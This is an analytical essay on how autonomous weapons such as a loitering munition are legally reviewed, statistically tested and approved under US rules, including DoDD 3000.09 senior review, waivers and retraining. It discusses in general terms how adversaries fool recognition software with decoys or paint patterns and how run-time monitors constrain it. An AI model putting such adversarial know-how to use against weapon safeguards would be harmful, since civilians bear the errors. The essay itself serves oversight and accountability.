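An anti-vehicle mine is a much simpler example than a loitering munition. Engineers might set one to explode under a load of 150 kilograms, assuming that no person weighs that much. But a nine-year-old girl who weighs 40 kilograms can exert a force equivalent to 167 kilograms by running downhill barefoot. The mine would kill her while working as specified, so a lawyer who asked only whether it met its specification would have missed the danger.

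Backstrom and Henderson therefore want engineers to give reviewers the measured probability that the weapon works correctly and the statistical confidence in that figure. Reviewers also need to know how uncertain the sensor readings are and how the components behave together. Once the weapon is in service, they need data from its missions. An army could collect this data by first using the weapon with a person approving each attack. If it can't afford enough tests, it should restrict the weapon's uses until experience provides the missing evidence.

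Backstrom and Henderson ask lawyers to identify their concerns early and turn them into requirements that engineers can measure. For example, a requirement could name the civilian lorries that most resemble a launcher and set a maximum error rate for each, in rain and at dusk. That would be much more useful to a tester than "must distinguish civilian vehicles".

Backstrom and Henderson also recommend assigning responsibility for each legally important test. Leading car makers do this for every component, every system and the whole vehicle. But in the American experience with weapons that combine several systems, no single programme manager answered for the performance of the whole, so a responsibility gap could arise even though every part had passed its tests.

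Lawyers also have to ask what a reliability figure means. A 95 per cent success rate may be a reasonable goal for a fuze, but Backstrom and Henderson point out that the same figure for target recognition could mean attacking the wrong thing one time in twenty. When Boulanin and colleagues asked whether a weapon with a 5 per cent failure rate could pass a review, practitioners said it depended on the case. States also disagree on whether human performance is the right comparison.

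Writers since 2012 have mostly added to the list of things a reviewer might not know. Boulanin and colleagues add the data and AI methods behind the recognition software, because these affect what the software can't perceive. They also cite Tim McFarland's 2020 book on autonomous weapons for the problem of "unknown unknowns". Reviewers may not know a fact because nobody could anticipate it, as with an enemy's behaviour, or because nobody realised that it mattered.

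In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja note that companies may hold extensive performance data, but that contracts and trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it with the government. The problem is worse for a country that imports the weapon and has few AI specialists.

Buchan also worries about neural networks, because developers can't always explain the networks' output. A munition may have an excellent record of telling launchers from lorries, but without a technical explanation, he writes, this "may be more luck than judgement". He would require the engineers to convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit the system to defensive use or stable environments, insist on direct human control, or reject it.

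This standard is demanding, and perhaps too demanding if it requires an explanation of every decision, since nobody expects a soldier to explain how they recognise a truck. But an explanation gives people some grounds for predicting what the software will do where it hasn't been tested. Without one, the reviewer should keep the approval close to the range of targets, terrain, weather, interference and uses for which there is evidence.

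### Does a test summary give the lawyer understanding?

Suppose the only test results in a munition's file are that target recognition is 95 per cent accurate and that the system passed. The lawyer who approves it knows that the engineers were satisfied, but not whether the figure describes the vehicles the munition looked at or the ones it attacked. The two figures may be very different on a road where almost all the traffic is civilian. She doesn't understand the weapon herself and is trusting people who may, so she couldn't tell a commander when not to use it.

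A summary of three or four pages could give the lawyer enough information. Suppose she reads that the munition mistook lorries carrying pipes for rocket launchers, mostly at dusk, and that nobody tested it in snow. She then knows roughly what the weapon can do, what harm it may cause and the limits of the evidence. The first part of the tracing condition requires her to understand a system's capabilities and effects, not its internal calculations, so she could meet it without being able to read the code.

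Under the 2018 definition, a lawyer who could have asked for the full report or ordered another test, but did not, is still "in the position to understand" the weapon. This does not apply if the manufacturer refused the lawyer's request or the lawyer lacked the security clearance to read the results. Secrecy within a programme can therefore rule out one of the few people who might have met the condition.

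The reviewer must also know that others will hold her responsible, and the American position on reviews gives her little reason to think so. If only the commander using the weapon has to comply with the rules on attacks, a reviewer can reasonably see a mistaken attack on a delivery van as the commander's failure, even if the error was in her own file.

### Whether national reviews are enough

Nobody in the debate seems to want fewer reviews, but participants disagree about whether reviews under existing law are enough to keep autonomous weapons lawful or whether states also need new international rules.

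Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call reviews a critical mechanism when states do them properly. Reviewers can stop inherently unlawful weapons, and can restrict others where they would not comply with the law predictably and reliably. A good practical argument for this view is that a reviewer can examine a particular munition and its classified test results, whereas diplomats have to write rules for weapons they haven't seen. But Sanders and Copeland concede that few states have shown how they conduct reviews and that no standard method exists.

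In 2016, after several states suggested building an international response around national reviews, the campaign group Article 36 called wider and better reviews welcome and necessary, but insufficient. Boulanin and colleagues share the concern about uneven reviews. Without agreed standards, two countries could apply very different methods to the same munition. States do not consistently consider human rights law, for example. Even a very good review can't guarantee lawful use, they say, because so much depends on the situation. Commanders also need legal advice during operations, which Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make available when necessary.

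Supporters can answer much of this by improving the reviews. Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and Article 36 drew lessons from other fields of regulation, which suggest publishing some results, reopening reviews when evidence of harm appears, involving independent bodies in enforcement and holding politicians accountable for the outcome. Goussac and Liivoja add that governments can build confidence by explaining their procedures even when they keep the results secret. They also argue that national reviews will inevitably help implement any international measures, particularly while states have no agreed way to verify one another's military AI. But they accept that reviews do not have the same role or effect as international rules.

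Better procedures would not resolve a more basic disagreement about what the law requires. Some people read the laws of war as regulating only the effects of an attack, in which case a sufficiently accurate munition could be lawful with no person involved in selecting the target. Others think the law requires a human being to make certain judgements, in which case no test score would be high enough to make such a weapon lawful. Reviewers normally apply their own government's reading, so two conscientious reviewers with identical test reports could reach opposite conclusions.

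Some opposition to autonomous weapons is also moral. Backstrom and Henderson quote a 2012 statement in which three members of Article 36 argued that machines should not make decisions to kill and injure. Finding that a weapon complies with existing law does not answer that objection.

The critics have the stronger case on whether reviews are enough. Reviews are valuable because a careful government can use them to keep unlawful munitions out of its own arsenal. But other countries can't check whether it did so, and most parties to the Protocol have no known review procedure. The supporters are right that a treaty would not remove the need to test and review each weapon. A rule requiring predictable weapons, for instance, would achieve little if nobody measured how predictable they were.

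### Software that only recommends a target

Suppose the army changes the loitering munition so that the software sends the operator a picture when it finds a match, and the munition attacks only if the operator presses a button. The army might no longer call it an autonomous weapon, although the same software still finds the targets.

Armies also use such software separately from any weapon, usually calling it a "decision-support system". Relying on press and human rights reports, Buchan discusses three that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. In his account, human analysts check the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and people make the final decisions about attacks.

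Buchan considers all three to be means of warfare because they help to identify or locate targets, even though a person takes the final decision. He thinks reviewers of Where's Daddy? must warn commanders that attacks on people at home risk excessive civilian harm, and must require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. They should also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition. Article 36 does not oblige Israel to conduct this review, because Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

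Backstrom and Henderson had already treated software as a means and method of warfare when it analyses target data and proposes a target. In their example, a screen shows a vehicle and gives a 75 per cent probability that the passenger's body matches "Colonel John Smith" and a 90 per cent probability that his voice does. The operator sees only the analysed data, not the images or recordings behind it. She can approve the attack but has very little to check the recommendation against.

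Not every state would review recommendation software. Buchan notes that the United States requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of means of warfare more generally. Such software would therefore need review only if it was an integral part of a weapon. By contrast, a post on the ICRC's blog (2022) argues for extending scrutiny to technologies far from the battlefield that significantly contribute to the fighting.

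To avoid the argument over categories, Goussac and Liivoja endorse the approach in Damian Copeland's *A Functional Approach* (Lieber Institute, 2024). Reviewers ask what a system does, whether international law regulates that function, and whether the state can comply when using it. This seems the most sensible solution. Otherwise, a government could avoid reviewing a munition's recognition software by selling the aircraft and keeping the computer that runs the software, even though the software would still confuse pipes with rockets and the reviewer would still need to know when it does.

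### When a change requires a new review

Military AI usually changes after its review. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some of these systems to buying a service rather than a product, because developers must keep changing them to maintain or improve their performance.

*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by the US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium that year. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the attackers' sensors stop recognising the tanks. The attackers update the software, and the enemy tries something else. Each update may have to be ready within hours.

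Under US Army rules, a weapon's legal opinion is no longer valid if soldiers substantially change the weapon's intended use or expected effects. A central legal office must then review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough think this office could not keep up in a contest where weapons are often retrained, and ask the Army to define when retraining counts as a substantial change.

Other governments have different rules for when to repeat a review. Buchan reports that Britain promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability, and that Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their service life. Buchan rejects continuous review and keeps to his test of material change. Boulanin and colleagues report support for re-reviewing software when an update changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects how the law applies. They also list new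 information about performance as a reason for a review, so if the munition hits a bus, lawyers should review it again even though nobody has changed the software.

Three possible changes to the munition show how hard it can be to apply these tests.

- **New model weights.** Weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that determine what it recognises. After retraining to find tanks covered in tyres, the munition might also start attacking farm trailers loaded with tyres. Nobody can reliably see this by reading the numbers. Engineers have to repeat the tests before anyone can say whether the change was material, so a project manager should not be able to classify retraining as routine maintenance without new results.
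- **A new sensor.** Replacing a daylight camera with a thermal one changes what the software can detect and how it fails. Much of the old test evidence would no longer apply, and a new review seems necessary on any of these readings.
- **A new theatre.** The army moves the munition from a desert to farmland with tractors and snow. Nobody has modified anything, so the US Army rule that McKee and Colclough describe might not require a review. The British wording could, because the use has changed. If the original approval covered only open desert, the commander has no approval for the new setting in any case.

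The third change may be the easiest to miss, because no engineer has to submit a request. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions for which reviewers had approved a weapon, so they could tell whether they needed another review or only ordinary legal advice. A weapon that keeps learning in use is the extreme case, because there may be no single moment when anyone knows to ask whether it needs another review.

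The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also change over time. McKee and Colclough suggest that lawyers in individual units could write preliminary reviews for approval further up the chain of command, or that headquarters could review the basic weapon and leave modifications to lawyers in the theatre. They also propose a fast-track board that would use AI to help decide which cases are urgent.

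A lawyer who reviews a weapon in the theatre knows the terrain and can tell the commander directly what the review found, but may have no engineer to consult. If an update arrives in the morning and the unit wants to use it that night, the lawyer's only evidence may be the developer's description of what changed.

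## What can testing prove about an autonomous weapon, and how surely?

A developer's description of an update is weak evidence, since the developer wants to sell the weapon and may have tested it only in situations its engineers thought of. Armed forces therefore run their own tests, and they need them even more for an autonomous weapon than for a tank. A tank driver notices fog and slows down, so testers can leave fog largely to the driver's training, but an autonomous weapon has to cope with fog by itself. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), removing the operator's control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

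### What each step leaves on paper

The United States publishes many of its test rules, so one can trace how they would apply to the loitering munition from the previous section, which searches a marked area for rocket launchers. The programme manager, the official in charge of buying the weapon, sets up a test team that includes users, safety officers and specialists in AI and statistics. The table shows the later steps, mainly under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). "Director" means the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports on tests independently of the armed services. The Pentagon cut the Director's office sharply in 2025.

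| Step | What people do | Document | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Turn the army's needs into goals that testers can measure | Test and evaluation master plan | Programme manager and test team; the Director approves it for programmes on an oversight list |
| Verification | Check hardware and software against the specification | Test data and a list of known deficiencies | Programme manager |
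| Simulation | Compare simulated flights with real ones and decide what the simulation is good for | Validation plan and report; accreditation plan and report | The simulation's manager validates; the service's operational test agency accredits |
| Developmental tests | Find faults while engineers can still fix them | Results, which a readiness review examines | The armed service certifies that the weapon is ready for operational tests |
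| Operational tests | Have trained operators use the weapon in realistic conditions | Test plan; agency's report; Director's own report for programmes on the list | Test agency and Director |
| Monitoring after fielding | Watch for changes in performance | Monitoring plan, with criteria that trigger new tests | Programme manager, with the test agency |

For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds two short documents to the master plan. A data card explains where the training data came from and how people labelled it. A model card gives the software's intended uses, its limits and its results in different conditions. A good model card probably comes closest in the sequence to documented understanding, though a named person must still have read and understood it.

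Much of the verification happens inside the company that builds the weapon. Government testers want the training data, the model and an account of how the developer trained it, and they have to get access written into the contract early. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), which came out of the Director's office, argues that many of the test methods AI researchers have developed don't suit defence purchases, because one organisation builds the system and another has to test it.

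The rules are strict about small departures from the plan. A test lead who changes an operational test while it is under way must record the change and sign it. If the team loses data that the plan called for, the test counts as incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement. A major programme can't go beyond low-rate production until the Director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on the programme's initial operational tests.

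All this produces plenty of records, but each covers only part of the weapon. The simulation's manager knows where the simulated flights differ from real ones, and the test lead knows what went wrong on the range. The Director's report brings the parts together, but only for programmes on the oversight list. That list contains the most expensive programmes and others that the Director adds because they are militarily important or interest Congress, so a cheap munition might never be on it.

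### How many clean launches are enough?

Suppose the army launches ten munitions at ten test sites, each with a rocket launcher and some civilian lorries, and all ten attack the launcher. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided the trials are independent. Testers look for the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time. They set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and get

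*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The 95 per cent describes the method. A tester who used it on many different weapons would set the bound too low for at most one in twenty of them.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 launches that the tests can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% | about 260 |
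| 30 | about 9.5% | about 95 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 10 |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 1 |

Ten clean launches in a demonstration are weak evidence of reliability, because a munition that attacks the wrong vehicle one time in twenty would still produce them about 60 per cent of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials if none fails and 473 if one does.

Testers need many more trials when a commander needs to know the rate for a particular setting. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and five types of target make sixty combinations, and 299 clean trials in each comes to 17,940. Even then, as many as three of the sixty bounds could be wrong on average. To be 95 per cent confident in all sixty at once, testers would need about 700 clean trials in each, or about 42,000 altogether. But the Department of Defense's guidebook lists sun angle, vegetation,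 wildlife, bystanders, enemy action and many other factors, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions.

Testers can pool results from different conditions, but then the bound holds only for the mixture they tested. Suppose 290 launches in the desert and ten in snow all succeed. The army can say that the failure rate is below 1 per cent for operations that are about 97 per cent desert. For snow alone, it can say only that the rate is below 26 per cent. If all 300 launches had been in the desert, the formula would give no bound for snow, and another 3,000 desert launches would not change that.

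Independence is easy to overstate as well. Three hundred pictures of the same six lorries are closer to six trials than to three hundred.

Some test scores also depend on the mix of vehicles in the test. Suppose testers show the software 500 launchers and 500 lorries, and it picks out 475 of the launchers and 25 of the lorries. Its recall, the share of launchers it finds, is 95 per cent. Its precision, the share of its picks that are launchers, is also 95 per cent. On a road with 20 launchers and 980 lorries, the same error rates would lead it to pick out 19 launchers and 49 lorries. Recall would still be 95 per cent, but precision would fall to 28 per cent, so most of the vehicles it would attack would be civilian, even though the software was unchanged and the original test report was accurate.

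### Why learned software is harder to test

The arithmetic is the same for an ordinary fuze, but an engineer who has tested one at −20 and +40 degrees can use physics to predict what it will do at 10 degrees. The guidebook points out that for learned software there may be no physical model that reliably predicts the output, so good results on either side of an untested condition are much weaker evidence of how the software will perform in that condition.

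Learned software also has no complete specification. Engineers supply examples, and the software finds patterns in them that separate rocket launchers from other things. The engineers don't write down what a launcher looks like from every angle, half under a net, in rain. Verification can confirm that they trained the software as planned and that it runs properly on the munition's computer, but not that it has learned the right pattern, because there is no written description to check it against.

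When the software has learned the wrong rule, its failures cluster. The guidebook gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red, regardless of shape. It performs perfectly on a test track where the only red objects are stop signs, but on a street with red awnings it stops at every shop. An average failure rate of 1 per cent can therefore conceal a rate near 100 per cent in one village. Munitions with the same software would probably all make the same mistake there, whereas ten tired soldiers would make different ones.

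An enemy will look for such places and create more of them. Random trials estimate how often a failure occurs by chance, which is a poor guide once somebody is trying to cause it. If a pattern of paint fools the software, it doesn't matter much that only one vehicle in 10,000 carried it before the war.

Finally, test results apply only to the version tested. The Department of Defense's manual on AI testing warns that the same training data can produce different models on different training runs, and testers are also meant to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a smaller computer. Once the munition is retrained, the 299 clean launches are evidence about a version the army no longer uses. In practice testers repeat some of the old trials and argue that the new version is similar enough, which may be reasonable but is a judgement rather than a test result. If a weapon keeps learning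 after it enters service, a test shows only how it behaved at the time. The weapon may even lose what it learned about rare but important situations because it meets so many ordinary ones.

People also find new uses for weapons. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out how to use the same bomb. A crew that improvises can watch the result and adjust. With an autonomous munition, testers would have to find out whether the software can handle the new task.

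### What helps

Simulation can supply far more test missions than live flights can. A fast simulator could run 2,995 missions overnight. The guidebook recommends running the weapon's actual software in a simulator where possible, including in situations that are too dangerous to stage. But more flights reduce only the errors that come from chance. If the simulated rain never leaves drops on the camera lens, a million flights will all share that mistake. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires estimates of the uncertainty from both chance and errors in the simulation, and it forbids validating a simulation with the data used to build it. Where no real flights exist for comparison, the test agency may be unable to accredit the simulation. Simulation can therefore extend the results of a small number of real launches, but testers still need real flights in conditions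 such as snow before they trust simulations of those conditions.

Testers can also plan the real launches better by using a designed experiment, in which they change several conditions at once according to a statistical plan. For the sixty combinations above, twenty launches are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, such as snow with a launcher under a net. This is a very efficient way to find faults that one or two conditions cause. It doesn't show a failure rate below 1 per cent in each combination, unless the analyst assumes that results in one combination are evidence about results in another. That assumption is safer for a fuze than for a neural network. The plan also leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list.

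Adversarial testing tries to cover those omissions. A team plays the enemy and tries to fool the software with decoys, jamming or altered vehicles, and automated searches can look for inputs near the point where the software's output changes. A successful attack proves that the software has a weakness, but if the attacks fail, the army knows only that this team, with its own ideas about the enemy, didn't find one in the time available. Testers also can't turn the results into an ordinary failure rate, because they deliberately chose the hardest cases.

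None of these methods can cover every situation, so engineers also add run-time monitors. A monitor is simple, predictable software that checks the complicated software and can override it. One could abort the munition's attack if the munition leaves the marked square or loses its radio link. But a monitor can enforce only limits it can measure, such as position. To check whether a vehicle is civilian, it would need recognition software with much the same weaknesses as the software it monitors.

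Unlike testing, formal verification proves mathematically that software satisfies a precise statement for every input the proof covers. Engineers might prove that once the munition's computer accepts an abort command, it can never send the signal that arms the warhead, something no number of trials could show. But proofs take a lot of work for large systems, and they depend on assumptions about the physical world, such as whether the radio signal arrives. Engineers also cannot prove that the weapon "attacks only rocket launchers", because that requirement has no precise statement. Formal methods are probably best used on the monitor and the abort system, which are small enough to verify and matter most when the recognition software is wrong.

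The guidebook accepts that complete testing before fielding will often be impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare, so it expects testing to continue in service. This is sensible, but once the munition attacks without a person's approval, the people under its flight path are exposed to any failures the earlier tests missed.

### The operator is part of the system

The figures so far concern the munition alone. In the version with a radio link, a mistaken dive kills someone only if the operator also fails to call it off. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) report on a conference session in Seoul where specialists from several defence and research organisations argued for testing people and software together. They write that software that is 90 per cent reliable and easier to work with may perform better overall than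 software that is 95 per cent reliable but whose errors the user struggles to correct.

Suppose one program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and operators catch five of them, so 45 get through. Another makes 100 mistakes, but its display helps operators catch 70, so only 30 get through. The first program would score better in a test of the software alone, even though more of its mistakes get through in use. Operators can also add mistakes by overruling the software when it is right.

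Helmer and his co-authors say that many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine, and that testers generally don't check whether people do. This is a serious gap, because governments often cite the human operator as their main safeguard. A useful test would show operators a lorry carrying pipes at dusk, which the software keeps identifying as a launcher, and count how many call off the dive in the seconds they have.

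Such tests are hard to do in large numbers. Helmer and colleagues expect at best tens of participants for most systems. If thirty operators each face one planted mistake and all thirty catch it, the miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent under the formula. Repeating the test a hundred times with each operator doesn't help much, since they soon learn to expect a planted mistake. Simulation can't make up for the small number of participants either, because nobody has a validated way to simulate the human part.

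The Pentagon's AI testing manual requires operational testers to examine how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. These requirements come close to the first part of the tracing condition. Testers can then measure whether operators understand a weapon instead of inferring it from course attendance. But the test covers only the operators who took part, and whether anyone else learns the results depends on what the army does with the report.

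### Are military testers ready for this?

In 2023, after a study of more than a year, a National Academies committee found that the US Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the rigour it applied to other weapons, Federal News Network reported. This was partly because the Air Force had built its test facilities for physical hardware. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) nevertheless credits the service with 75 years of rigorous testing, specialised staff, steady funding and its own test organisations. The committee thought other federal agencies faced similar difficulties. The National Academies' announcement, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), calls for immediate and sustained investment in areas including staff, digital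 infrastructure and test processes.

That finding is three years old, and the department has since issued the manuals and guidebooks discussed above. They are an improvement on paper, but they have large, acknowledged gaps. The December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore not cover a drone that had taught itself tactics in a simulator. According to the 2025 guidebook, the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

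The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that technical scores may not match performance in operations, so testers should keep revising what they measure. CNAS (2025) also wants test safety rules to reflect the lower risk to human life when a system has no crew. This could matter a good deal because cheaper, quicker tests allow more trials. Even with written procedures, though, the Air Force would need ranges, statisticians and munitions for 299 launches, and we can't tell from the published rules alone whether it now has them.

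### Knowing what it does and knowing why

Suppose an army has tested the munition thoroughly. In 1,200 launches it attacked the wrong vehicle twice, both times a lorry carrying pipes at dusk. The testers have a behavioural understanding of the munition, meaning they know what it does, how often and in which conditions. They don't know what in those two images led the software to select the lorry, or how much each feature counted. Testing provides much less of this explanatory understanding.

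Tracing probably requires only the behavioural kind. The 2018 definition covers a system's capabilities and the effects of its use, and the law seems to have a similar focus. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) hold that a user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of an autonomous weapon in an attack, even without knowing the exact target, time or place. People already answer for many things they can't explain. A police dog handler can say when the dog is likely to bite without knowing any neuroscience, and we blame the handler who lets it loose in a playground. Explanation isn't enough by itself. An engineer who could describe every layer of the network but had never seen the test results wouldn't know how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

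But behavioural evidence applies only within tested conditions, and someone has to decide whether today's conditions are among them. That depends on what the software reacts to. If long parallel shapes caused the two mistakes, the tests don't cover a farm with stacks of irrigation pipe, even if the terrain and weather match exactly. If low light caused them, the weapon may be safe to use there at noon. A commander who has only the failure rate can't tell which differences matter, and so can't tell whether the test results apply.

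Tracing responsibility therefore seems to need some explanatory understanding. Somebody must know which features of a scene change the munition's behaviour, but need not know how the network computes its answer. Testers can find out much of this by experiment, for example by changing the lorry's load while keeping the light the same, then changing the light while keeping the load the same. They can also record the software's internal states during a launch, which the guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation. A test programme could meet this requirement, which is more modest than Buchan's requirement that engineers make the system explainable.

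War constantly pushes weapons outside tested conditions, where knowing a few sensitivities won't let anyone predict much. That is a reason against launching the weapon, but responsibility can still be traced if someone does. A commander who sends a munition over snow-covered farmland when it has been tested only in desert is answerable for it, like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system. She can't claim to be reasonably certain of the effects, and the test report is good evidence that she knew this.

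## Who has to sign before the United States fields an autonomous weapon?

If testers find that a munition attacked the wrong vehicle twice in 1,200 launches, someone has to decide whether it is reliable enough to use in war. The United States publishes its rules for this decision, including which officials must approve the weapon. It is the best-documented example of a state combining legal review, testing and approval by specific officials in one procedure.

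All weapons covered by the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) need a legal review and testing. For some of them, the directive also requires senior review, in which high-ranking officials approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. Legal review is the oldest of the three requirements. It has been American policy since 1974, and lawyers now conduct it under Directive 5000.01, the department's basic rules for buying equipment.

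The directive determines who has to approve an autonomous weapon. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy when the 2023 version came out, called the changes relatively minor. He also told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover early scientific and technical work, Breaking Defense reported.

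### Which weapons need senior review

The loitering munition from the earlier sections would need senior review because its software selects the vehicles it attacks. The operator's radio link makes the munition "operator-supervised" but does not exempt it from that review. If the operator had to press a button before each attack, the munition would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review, even with the same recognition software.

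The directive exempts four groups:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
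- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The second exemption makes sense for a ship's crew that has only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But a sentry gun that selects people as targets by itself needs senior review, even if it guards a base.

Exempt weapons still need tests, a legal review and trained operators. The department's purchasing rules are also supposed to require officials to document each exemption, before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or unarmed systems. It probably also doesn't cover software that only recommends targets on a headquarters computer, unless that software counts as part of a weapon.

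The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on what the armed forces intend. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius drones from the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to attack. If such a restriction were only a software setting, a unit under pressure could switch it off. The directive makes combatant commanders, the officers who direct American forces in a region or type of operation, responsible for preventing this unless the weapon has senior approval.

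Just Security also finds it unclear how narrow a "specific target group" must be. The directive's glossary partly answers this by excluding a general class of targets and even a particular model of tank. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The formation the operator selected no longer exists, and the directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one. If it may, a weapon that never went through senior review would be determining which vehicles in the area had belonged to the formation.

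### What the officials have to find

The military department, agency or special operations command that wants the weapon submits it for approval. Three senior officials then have to approve it at each stage. A working group supports the senior officials, and its members represent the Defense Department's lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
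|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training let them do so |
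| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Limits and failures | The weapon stops or asks the operator if it can't keep to the intended time and area; the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety and security measures are in place, and somebody monitors changes in the environment, data and use |
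| Training | No separate finding | Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

For most programmes, formal development begins only after an early design review, so engineers can build and test a lot before anyone has to approve it. The definition of fielding is much stricter and covers any operational use, including use of prototypes, so an army can't avoid the second approval by calling the munitions it sends to a war experimental.

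The directive attaches no number to any of the findings on testing. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none. The officials could accept 30 launches without a failure or insist on 299. Some flexibility is reasonable, because the tolerable error rate depends on the setting. But the officials decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and the directive doesn't require them to write the number down.

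"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is even less precise. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. That is a fair reason not to write one rule for every weapon, but a weaker reason for approving a particular weapon without stating what its operator must be able to see and decide.

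### Modified weapons and waivers

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if the change takes it outside what the officials approved. The U.S. Department of Defense lists substantial changes to algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets and likely enemy countermeasures. Moving the munition from desert to snowy farmland could therefore require a new review even if its software had not changed. This improves on rules that cover only changes to the weapon itself.

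Retraining is harder to classify. If engineers retrain the munition to recognise tanks covered in tyres, they change its weights but, on a narrow reading, not its algorithm. The better reading is that new weights count if they change what the munition attacks, since the directive is concerned with behaviour the officials haven't approved. The tyres may also count as a new enemy countermeasure. But the directive doesn't specify who decides whether a change is substantial. The service that owns the munition can ask the working group for advice, but the directive doesn't require it to.

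In "cases of urgent military need", any of the officials who approve weapons can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. A waiver leaves in place the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and train its operators, but it removes the senior officials' check that people have carried out those duties. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and give the expected duration, and it may have a classified annex. Soldiers may already have been using the weapon for a month when the committees read the notice. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports Congress receives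 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The update that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one that isn't public. The 2023 version therefore remains the best public guide to who must approve a weapon.

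The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can control, so it could support a shorter approval procedure or stricter tests. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help officials know which version of a munition's software the troops have when its manufacturer sends out updates.

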